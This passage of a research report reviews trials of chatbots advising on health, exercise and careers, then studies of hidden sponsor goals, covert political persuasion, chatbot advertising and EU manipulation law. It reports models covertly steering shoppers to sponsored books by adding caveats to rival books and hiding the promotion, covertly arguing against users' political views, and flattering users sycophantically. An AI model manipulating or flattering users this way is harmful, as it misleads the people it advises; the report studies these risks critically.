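- Actual share: 55%

The same method predicts 61% for the milder instructions, but the actual figure was 41%, even lower than the result for the cards. Based on the policy experiment, we would have expected a substantial effect in the wrong direction.

These errors don't prove that people are harder to influence about health. The cards, the products and Gemini's behaviour all differed between the two parts of the study, and any of these differences could have changed the odds ratio. But an odds ratio from a debate could also change in a clinic, because it measures a model's advantage over a particular alternative, and a patient's alternative might be a leaflet, a search engine or a nurse.

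We also can't correct a debate result by assuming that effects on health decisions are always smaller. The Chinese school trial found nearly four times as many bookings or vaccinations but no effect on willingness, while the trial in the US, Canada and the UK found higher intentions but no detectable effect on vaccination. A prediction based on attitudes would have underestimated the effect on behaviour in the Chinese trial and probably overestimated it in the other.

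Some broader findings from the debate experiments seem to hold for health too. Conversations can change what people say they prefer or intend, and those changes tend to fade within weeks. The size of the effect has to be measured for each decision, because sometimes even a closely related decision is a poor guide. Sehgal and colleagues describe an experiment on bowel cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home, but not more willing to have a colonoscopy.

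## Can a model change decisions about exercise, study and work?

Exercise should be easier to study than vaccination, because people make decisions about it every day and a phone or watch can record what they do. But few trials of language-model coaches have measured activity. A few randomized trials have looked at careers, but they rely on questionnaires, and the model has rarely done better than a written task on the same questions.

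### Exercise coaches and daily messages

Much of this work comes from Stanford University. *GPTCoach* (2024) describes a chatbot built on GPT-4 that interviews people about their exercise habits and helps them plan. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a phone app that combines a coaching chatbot with weekly plans, notifications and a picture of a garden that grows as the user exercises.

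Another Stanford project, My Heart Counts, uses a model to write short messages that suit a person's "stage of change", meaning how ready they are to become more active. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* tested whether people liked the messages. Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues, in *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study*, describe a trial to test whether the messages make people walk more.

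| Study | People | Length | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPTCoach* | 16 | One session | No comparison group | How the conversation felt |
| Jörke and colleagues | 54 | Four weeks | The same app without the model | Beliefs, enjoyment and recorded activity |
| *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* | 632 | One comparison of messages | Messages by human experts | Which message people preferred |
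| Schmiedmayer and colleagues | 1,000 planned | Two weeks | A reminder to walk 7,000 steps | Recorded steps (no results yet) |

Of these four, only the Bloom study has results on recorded activity. Both of its groups became much more active. On average, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. But the group with the model gained 692 fewer steps a day than the group without it (standard error 432), with a 95% interval from about 1,540 fewer steps to 155 more.

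The study was too small to settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have had to be about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 432 = 1,210 steps a day

That is a lot to expect from a chatbot when the app already has plans and reminders. Everyone also had some version of the app, so we can't tell how much of the rise in both groups came from the app and how much came from joining a study that tracked people's steps and paid them up to $250.

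The model seemed to affect people's beliefs more than their activity. Agreement that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a 5-point scale with the model and 0.8 without it. Jörke and colleagues deliberately ran no significance tests on the survey answers, so these differences are only suggestive. They think such beliefs may help people keep exercising in the long run. Each week, the average daily step count of the group with the model rose by about 229 steps relative to the other group's, which is weakly consistent with that idea but could also be chance.

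In interviews, participants mostly credited the plans, the notifications and the garden for keeping them going. They valued the chatbot for suggesting an indoor walk when it rained and for adapting activities to physical limitations such as foot problems. Some wanted a tougher coach. One complained that the chatbot accepted whatever they proposed, and another said it was "talking me out of doing the work".

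People like messages written by models. In the My Heart Counts comparison, 68% preferred the model's message to one by a human expert, and two behavioural scientists who didn't know the source rated the model's messages as more likely to be effective (4.4 against 2.8 out of 5). These preferences and ratings don't show that the messages led anyone to walk further.

The trial by Schmiedmayer and colleagues, which began recruiting in March 2026, should be more informative. Each person gets a week of the model's messages and a week of generic reminders, in random order, while their phone counts their steps. Stanford Medicine's *my heart counts* (2026) describes the design as a way to separate "genuine effect from wishful thinking". Comparing people with themselves removes most of the noise from differences in fitness, and the researchers expect to detect a difference of 500 steps a day. However,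 a week is short enough for novelty to affect the results. The trial will also underestimate the effect of a good message if one sent in the first week still affects people in the second.

Other evidence is sparse. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a pilot trial of 36 patients in which those with a chatbot were more active than the control group. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of another digital assistant. A review, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, finds somewhat more consistent benefits for short-term health behaviour than for other outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* warns that most chatbot evaluations in its field are small, short or not randomized.

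Companies already sell AI coaches that read data from a user's watch. In Blake (2026), *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’*, users of Fitbit's Gemini coach complain of "unhinged" advice. These complaints suggest that a coach with access to someone's data can still give bad advice, but they don't show how often it does or whether people act on it.

### Expert ratings of training plans

In several studies, coaches rated training plans written by a model. Their ratings were mostly respectable, and were higher when the model had more information about the person.

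In *Reproducibility and quality of hypertrophy-related training plans*, coaching experts rated muscle-building strength plans written by GPT-4 and Google Gemini. They gave higher ratings when the request included more detail, and they preferred GPT-4's plans at every level of detail. In *More details, less variability*, ChatGPT's general fitness programmes also scored better, on every dimension, when the request included the person's height, weight, injury history and preferences. Many of these programmes included a sport the person enjoyed, such as basketball. Programmes written without those details were vaguer but still followed basic principles, with a warm-up and at least two strength sessions a week.

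In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, six interviewees compared a model's half-marathon plan with one by an expert running coach. All six thought the model's plan suited a first-time racer better, mainly because it was simpler. One described it as "a general average of many plans you would find on the internet". Such a plan may be fine for a healthy beginner, but much less so for someone with unusual needs. In *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training*, a study of elite swimmers, coaches gave ChatGPT-4's weekly plans average scores of 3.6 and 3.7, between "neutral" and "fairly effective". The swimmers gave them 2.8 and 3.1.

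Advice based on more data can still be flawed. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) describes a coaching system that uses data from wearable devices to project how a change of habits would affect a person's health. Lifestyle coaches and clinicians who didn't know which system had written each plan generally preferred its plans to generic ones. But for people who were already active and slept too little, its plans won only 30 of 50 comparisons, which is compatible with no real preference. Some of those plans recommended more walking when the person needed more sleep. Clinicians also thought some projections for people at high risk were too optimistic, such as a "health age" four or five years lower after 12 weeks.

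An overoptimistic projection might well motivate someone to start exercising, so a trial that only counted steps could make this error look like an advantage. Expert ratings of a written plan don't show whether people would stick to it, get fitter or get hurt.

### A runner with a sore knee

Personal data can make advice better and also harder to refuse, as with the woman whose health record showed brittle bones. The following invented case illustrates how hard it is to tell these effects apart.

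A man is training for a half-marathon in five weeks. His plan has a 16 km run on Sunday, but his knee has been sore since Tuesday. He asks a chatbot whether to keep to the plan. He could run the 16 km, do something shorter and easier, or rest and see a physiotherapist. Several features of the reply could affect what he does:

- **Order of the options.** If the reply starts with running the 16 km at a gentler pace and mentions rest last, he may stop reading once he reaches an answer he can accept.
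- **Choice of facts.** A coach might reasonably tell him that missing one long run rarely ruins a race. A coach might also tell him that long runs are the core of his training. The first fact makes it easier to rest and the second makes it harder, though a fact-checker might have no objection to either.
- **Agreement with his hopes.** He writes that he can't bear to waste five months of work. A sycophantic reply praises his determination, and he runs, although a plain warning might have stopped him.
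- **Missing injury history.** He had an operation on the same knee two years ago and doesn't think to mention it. A short, easy run might be reasonable advice for most people with a mild ache, but the operation is a good reason to see a physiotherapist first.

Now suppose the chatbot has stored details from earlier conversations, including the operation and the fact that he is running to raise money for the hospice that looked after his father. The operation affects which option is best for him. Mentioning the hospice could make him feel that he has to run, even though the fundraising doesn't affect the state of his knee.

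Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the model only the medical facts in some conversations, only the motivational facts in others, and both or neither in the rest. A physiotherapist who didn't know which facts the model had been given could judge the advice. The researchers would then need to check whether people ran on Sunday and how their knees were a month later. If the motivational facts made people follow good and bad advice equally often, those facts would have increased the model's influence without making it a better adviser.

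### Career plans after reflecting with GPT-4o

Studies of education and work measure actual decisions even less directly. Surveys show that students use chatbots to explore courses, but can't show whether the chatbots changed anyone's choice. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists a randomized experiment on generative AI and college students' career decisions, run from Shenzhen, but gives no results. In the UK trial of personal advice, about 65% of people who discussed their careers said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but following it could mean anything from updating a CV to resigning.

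The most detailed evidence comes from a 2025 trial by Serena Soh and colleagues at Stanford. Young adults spent four days on a career reflection programme in which they chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports the results and an audit of the conversations, completed in 2026 and submitted to a 2027 conference.

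The trial ran once with 165 students from universities and community colleges, and again with a national sample of 277 people recruited through Prolific, of whom 224 finished. Participants filled in two standard questionnaires about career identity before the programme, after it and a month later. The differences between the groups were statistically significant only in the national sample. The table compares people who talked to GPT-4o with those who used the form.

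| Outcome in the national sample | Difference (standardized coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Exploring their plans in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with their commitments | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Doubt about their career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about their career | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |

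These effects are small. A coefficient of −0.08 means a gap of either 0.08 or about 0.16 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers scaled the comparison. The effects are also differences between GPT-4o and the form, and daily surveys suggested that the programme worked in both formats. The results therefore don't show that talking to GPT-4o made people less committed than they had been at the start.

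### What the conversations contained

For the student sample, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to act as a "career reflection facilitator", ask one question at a time, offer suggestions and avoid overdoing praise. For the national sample, they instructed it to act as a "conversation partner", write one or two sentences at a time, avoid being overly agreeable and ask "gently challenging" questions. In both versions, the activities required it to get people to settle on a goal, a strategy or a next step. The researchers did not tell it to promote a career or to create doubt in either version.

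Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 messages from both samples, using models that they had first checked against human coders. In the national sample, 72% of GPT-4o's replies kept to the two-sentence limit. It praised or reassured people in 52% of its messages but challenged them in only 1.2%, and more than half of the participants were never challenged in four days. In the student sample, where the instructions didn't ask for challenges, the rate was 1.1%, so asking for them seems to have made no difference.

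The praise was not clearly related to any outcome, but how often GPT-4o asked someone to make a decision did predict doubt. It asked about ten times per person, and when people hesitated or wanted to combine two options, it almost always asked again. Just over half of those exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded these less firmly than their other commitments. The form, by contrast, presented each question once and accepted any answer.

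People who faced more of these requests had more doubts about their careers at the end, even after adjustment for their initial doubts (coefficient 0.25, interval 0.14 to 0.36). Nepal and colleagues think pressure to decide best explains the added doubt, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The link could also arise because undecided people get more requests and are likely to remain in doubt. It was the only one of 32 links that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was weaker and not significant among the students. The number of repeated requests, which should be the clearest sign of pressure, was not significantly linked to doubt. A trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that asks once or one that keeps asking would be a much better test.

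### Is less commitment a bad thing?

Whether doubts about a career plan are useful depends on the plan. A student who has drifted towards law because her parents are lawyers may benefit from a few doubts before she pays for the degree, while someone who has chosen nursing after years of thought may only lose time. The people who talked to GPT-4o were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers, which could be useful to a 25-year-old.

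Other results fit that reading less well. People in the GPT-4o group explored their plans in slightly less depth, whereas we might expect more depth if the conversations had led them to reconsider carefully. They also had a weaker sense of purpose. When the researchers asked them to describe in their own words how the study had changed their view of themselves, about two-thirds described no change. The programme was meant to help people explore and then commit, and by that standard the form did a little better. We don't know whether it was better for their careers, because nobody recorded which courses or jobs people later chose, or how those turned out.

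### Written exercises as a comparison

A trial with a newer kind of model and a more practical aim had a more favourable result. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, asked 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to set three career goals. Some talked to a coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for about 22 minutes, some spent at least 20 minutes on a written questionnaire, and the rest just typed in their goals. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale:

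- Claude: 3.45
- Written questionnaire: 3.34
- No support: 3.02

Claude did significantly better than no support, but not significantly better than the questionnaire. The 0.11-point gap between Claude and the questionnaire has an interval from roughly −0.25 to +0.47, so either could have a modest advantage.

People who had talked to Claude felt more accountable for their progress, and Schimpf and colleagues think this is what a conversation adds to written reflection. Feeling accountable might also have led people to report more progress than they made, and nobody checked the reports. Claude also led people to set more specific goals. Progress on "apply for two jobs by Friday" is easier to judge than progress on "move forward in my career", so a rating of 4 may not mean the same thing in each group.

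*Letters from Future Self* (2025) is a smaller experiment with a similar result. For a week, 36 young adults exchanged letters with a model playing their future self, chatted with it, or wrote both sides of the correspondence themselves. Letters from the model made the exercise more engaging, but the overall benefits for career thinking were about the same in all three groups.

These comparisons suggest that much of the benefit comes from thinking about the questions. A chatbot may still be worthwhile if people will talk to it but wouldn't fill in a 20-minute form. The trials can't show whether that is the case, because they paid or otherwise recruited people to do an assigned exercise.

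### Advice and encouragement in Kenya

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) describes a trial that could answer some of these questions. The trial has randomly assigned about 4,000 young jobseekers to guidance from an AI tool, a human mentor, both or neither. The tool uses questions about people's skills and preferences to recommend jobs that suit them and that local employers need to fill.

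Half of the people with access to the tool get only the recommendation. The others also have a conversation in which the tool helps them plan and encourages them to act. The recommendation is the same either way, so any difference between these groups must come from the conversation. The runner example needed the same kind of separation, but here the encouragement varies instead of the personal data.

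Six to nine months later, Baier will measure employment, earnings and how well people's jobs match the preferences they stated at the start. The plan also describes how to recognise persuasion that doesn't serve the jobseeker. If the guidance mainly informs people, they should end up in jobs that suit them and stay there. If it mainly persuades them, they may apply for more of the recommended jobs at first, then regret it and leave sooner. The trial is due to run until July 2027.

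## What if the adviser has a hidden goal, and what protects the user?

In the Kenyan trial, researchers will check whether career guidance leaves jobseekers better off. People who use a commercial chatbot rarely have anyone checking for them, and the company that runs it may have aims other than good advice. It might instruct the model to recommend the company's own courses, or a running shoe whose maker pays for each sale. The model has a hidden goal if the company doesn't tell the user about such an instruction.

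A hidden goal makes advice more like debate, because the model has a position to push. In the lottery experiment, GPT-5.5 had no side to argue and largely accommodated the people it advised, whereas a model with a sponsor would keep steering people back to the sponsor's product. But the user is less prepared than a debater, who can tell that the other side wants to change their mind. Someone who asks which shoes suit a sore knee probably takes the answer as impartial, so they have less reason to look for weaknesses in it.

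### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a hidden sponsor can steer shoppers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced at $7.40 on average. Participants chose expecting to receive the book, but the researchers later found that they couldn't deliver e-books and paid participants the price instead.

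The software secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. It did so at random, so sponsored books suited people no better or worse than the others, and someone who picked blindly would choose one 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** a search page with sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but gave every book its ordinary description.
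- **Persuasive chat:** the same chatbot, with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled chat:** the persuasive chatbot, with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- **Concealed chat:** the persuasive chatbot, with instructions to hide what it was doing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Results did not differ significantly between models.

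| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, about 34 more people in every 100 chose one than with the neutral chatbot. When it was also told to hide that it was promoting them, the increase fell to about 14 in every 100.

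The detection score needs some explanation. Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. The score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. In the persuasive chat, 22.3% of people noticed a bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

So people who became suspicious could usually tell which book the chatbot was promoting, but more than three-quarters never became suspicious.

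Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the models described the books. The models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on them than on the others, and more often linked them to the reader's own tastes. They rarely made things up. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was whether the models added caveats and warnings to the descriptions of rival books. The next best was whether they gave the rivals short, flat descriptions. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the analysis can't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it is consistent with the size of the effect, because a reader who sees five suitable books needs only a small reason to drop four of them.

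### What people did once they knew

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with search, which was not a significant drop.

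Salvi and colleagues are generous in concluding that the models had created real conviction. They note that people who had been through a sales pitch valued their books as much as everyone else and mostly stood by them afterwards. But about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book they had just picked, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred $2. Most people did not want any of the books very much, so there was little conviction to measure. Learning the truth also lowered the share who kept their book by 5 percentage points from about 35%, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

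### How much is a book like a training plan?

Some decisions about health and training closely resemble the book task. A person who asks a chatbot to recommend a sleep supplement, a fitness app or an online bookkeeping course has many acceptable options and can't easily inspect them. The chatbot chooses the shortlist, and the person may never learn what it left out.

Choosing a novel has much lower stakes than making a health decision, however. A bad novel wastes an evening, and the shoppers valued their books at less than $2. People may resist advice more when a choice is expensive or could hurt them, although the UK trial of personal advice found no reliable evidence of this. They also know things about their own health that help them judge the advice. A runner whose knee hurts on stairs can tell that a plan with hill sprints is wrong for him, but a shopper can't tell from a description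 that a novel is dull. The closest health evidence is Google DeepMind's supplement experiment, in which Gemini had no clear effect on whether people paid for a trial pack.

Participants also agreed not to look up the books online. Someone choosing a physiotherapist can read reviews or ask a friend, so the 61.2% may overstate what a sponsor could achieve with an important decision. But it may also understate it, because participants used the chatbot only once and the sponsored books were random. A real advertiser would choose people likely to want the product.

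The tactic that best predicted success is more worrying in medicine than in a bookshop, because a chatbot that lists the side effects of one treatment but not those of another seems to be showing ordinary medical caution. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, uneven warnings may have turned patients away from medicines and towards tests, even though the chatbot had nothing to sell. A sponsor who wanted that result could ask for the same warnings, which might all be true.

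### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion over a much longer period and found almost no effect. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the software randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

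The researchers measured support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to +3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

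Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

This explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the effect on those who heard it was:

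0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

Velez and colleagues report an effect of 0.068 before rounding, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert argument had a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. It also came up in the middle of a conversation about something else.

Timing also makes the contrast look larger. Participants in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while those in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people for whom the subject could have come up within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. They were not a random subset, so this is only a hint that the covert effect was larger at first and then faded.

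### Why the two experiments need not conflict

Everyone in the bookshop wanted help choosing a book, whereas the voters wanted help with recipes, trips and work, so the covert model could follow its instruction only when the conversation gave it an opportunity. An additional test by Velez and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and randomly gave half of them a version instructed to present it favourably instead of evenly. The instruction resembled the one about basic income, but this time everybody discussed the subject. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

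The shoppers also had no opinion to give up, whereas the voters already had one on basic income, and the model argued against it. A shopper who wanted a good thriller, for example, would have been happy with any of five. The model also controlled which books the shoppers could choose from, and that is a more direct kind of power than making a remark about politics.

A hidden goal in health advice would be closer to the bookshop on the first of these points. A seller of sleeping tablets doesn't need a chatbot to bring up sleep, because people who sleep badly will raise it themselves. OpenAI estimates that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The two companies count differently, but the gap is wide. Whether health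 advice resembles the bookshop in other ways depends on the person. Someone with no idea how to treat a stiff shoulder is like the shoppers, while someone who distrusts vaccines is more like the voters.

People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They did not clearly use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid for at least ten conversations a week. In both experiments, a more forceful model was more persuasive and easier to notice. This gives companies some reason for restraint, but the reason is weak where most users don't notice the persuasion.

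### Labels, disclosure and warnings

Labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, did little in the bookshop. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, which was not a significant difference. The reported standard errors imply an interval from about 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher, so labels may have a modest benefit, but even a 12.5-point drop would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with separately recruited people.

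Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to what the chatbot was telling them. An advertisement beside a list of search results is easy to skip, but in a conversation the chatbot may label one book as sponsored and steer people toward it by describing another without enthusiasm. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

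Telling people they are dealing with an AI protects them even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most people believed the label. Disclosure could even make people more receptive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. In the GPT-4 debate trial, too, people who believed they were facing an AI changed their views more. There are good reasons to tell people they are talking to an AI, but anyone who opens ChatGPT for advice already knows that, and doesn't know whether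 somebody is paying for the answer.

Warnings about motive may work better. Velez and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers on political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped to protect people, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased. But in politics, people are used to speakers having a side. The bookshop also warned people about motive, telling them that the chatbot would promote certain books, and most of them followed the chatbot's advice anyway. Perhaps they didn't mind a sponsor when so little was at stake. A test with an expensive product would show whether people mind when more is at stake.

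### Second opinions

A second opinion could help even a user who doesn't recognise the bias. Neither experiment tested this, and the shoppers had agreed not to search the web, but the bookshop experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. The neutral chatbot used the same catalogue, and its users chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance. A shopper who took the same request to an adviser without a sponsor would usually have heard a fairer account of the other books.

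Fewer than a quarter of the people in the persuasive chat suspected anything, so most users who wait until something seems wrong before seeking a second opinion won't seek one. For a decision about surgery or an expensive course, it is safer to seek one every time.

The second adviser also needs to be independent of the first. Another conversation with the same chatbot may follow the same hidden instruction. Different chatbots can also share a bias: all six models in the Sichuan study were much less cautious about recommending tests than medicines. Companies may also try to plant favourable material on the websites that chatbots search, which could affect several chatbots at once. For a health decision, a pharmacist or doctor who can examine the person adds information that a second chatbot lacks.

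Auditors could do some of this checking for everyone. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes. Salvi and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that auditing is difficult without access to a system's goals and logs. In their own study, for example, no single description of a book would look suspicious, and the bias appears only when someone compares many descriptions and knows which books have sponsors.

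### Limits on personal data

The evidence suggests that restricting models' access to personal data would do little to protect users, because the data makes models only slightly more persuasive. The *Science* study found a gain of less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were much more persuasive than a single generic message.

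Limits on stored data also don't cover what people reveal as they talk, such as knee pain when they ask for advice about it. In the bookshop, linking a book to the reader's tastes was the only form of praise that clearly predicted success, and people have to describe their tastes when they ask for a recommendation.

Limits on personal data may affect who receives a sales pitch more than how well it works. An advertiser who can single out people with insomnia doesn't need a more persuasive message. Privacy is also a reason to keep health information away from advertisers, whether or not the information makes anyone easier to persuade.

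### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. About 1.2 billion people use the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see a labelled ad below an answer, that a separate system selects the ads, and that advertisers can't alter what the model writes. Users have to take the company's word for this, but if it is accurate, the arrangement is closer to the neutral bookshop than to the persuasive one, because the model has no instruction to sell.

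The system may use a person's past chats and stored memories to choose ads, unless they switch this off. They can also avoid ads entirely by accepting lower usage limits. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, ads based on past chats were not available at first. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent for these ads, but not for ads based on the current conversation.

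OpenAI has loosened its rules on health ads during the year. Its original announcement kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health". The *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, now keep ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, serious mental distress, or other kinds of vulnerability. In the US, approved advertisers may promote hospitals, medical tests, dental services and dietary supplements. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports a new service that places such ads for American hospital groups. Outside the US, OpenAI still prohibits most health ads.

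Exercise falls largely outside these restrictions. OpenAI allows ads for fitness equipment and workout programmes that make no medical claims, and for education, but not for health coaching or detox programmes. A half-marathon plan is therefore a likely place for an ad. If the runner mentions a sore knee, it is less clear whether an ad can appear, because under the policy a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule ads out. OpenAI's separate rules for shopping inside ChatGPT are stricter about supplements, which they exclude altogether.

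Other companies have made different choices:

- **Google** promises clear labels on ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that it is extending them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Google once kept healthcare ads out of its AI-written search summaries, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* records. In 2026 it began a small American test of them in AI Mode, according to Rijo, in *Google tests healthcare ads in AI Mode for US English-language queries*.
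- **Meta** announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2025) reports that users can't opt out, but that the UK, the EU and South Korea were exempt at first. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health for this, as 9to5Mac notes. But a chat about hiking can lead to ads for hiking boots, in an example from MacRumors (2025), so Meta may treat much advice about exercise as an ordinary interest.
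- **Anthropic** has committed to keeping Claude free of ads, sponsored answers and unsolicited product placements, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

All of these rules cover the companies' own services, but a shop, gym or clinic can build an assistant on the same models and write its own instructions, much as the researchers did for the bookshop. There, the developers' training did not prevent covert promotion, and no company's model differed significantly from the rest. That training may have limited outright lies, which were rare. Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini, for this problem in its manipulation study, and Gemini also used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to. In the bookshop, removing the instruction to sell reduced sponsored choices far more than adding a label did. The share of people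 choosing a sponsored book was 34 percentage points lower without the instruction and about 6 points lower with a label. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose separating recommendations from commercial aims and having outsiders audit the instructions.

### Article 5 and "significant harm"

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation outright. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and its ban on manipulative systems has four conditions, all of which must hold:

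1. The system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The concealed version of the bookshop might well meet the first three, but it could hardly meet the fourth, since the worst outcome was a disappointing novel. At the other extreme, a chatbot that hid a sponsor's interest while talking someone with chest pain out of calling an ambulance would be a strong candidate for the ban. Much commercial advice lies in between, such as advice to buy an overpriced supplement that does nothing, or a course that costs a few thousand euros and leads nowhere. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator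 Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment.

It is also hard to prove that the harm condition is met. Experiments on hidden goals measure what people choose, and very few studies of chatbot advice of any kind have followed people long enough to see whether they were worse off. A regulator could use an experiment like the bookshop one to show that a model had changed thousands of decisions and still lack proof of significant harm.

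A company can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerable people. The law firm CMS gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Advertising that falls short of these bans may still break consumer or data protection law.

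### Persuasion that serves the user

A person who wants to give up smoking may want an adviser who argues back. He has already decided to quit, so a chatbot that goes along with him when he is tempted to smoke is no use. The same persuasive ability that sold sponsored books could help him keep to his decision.

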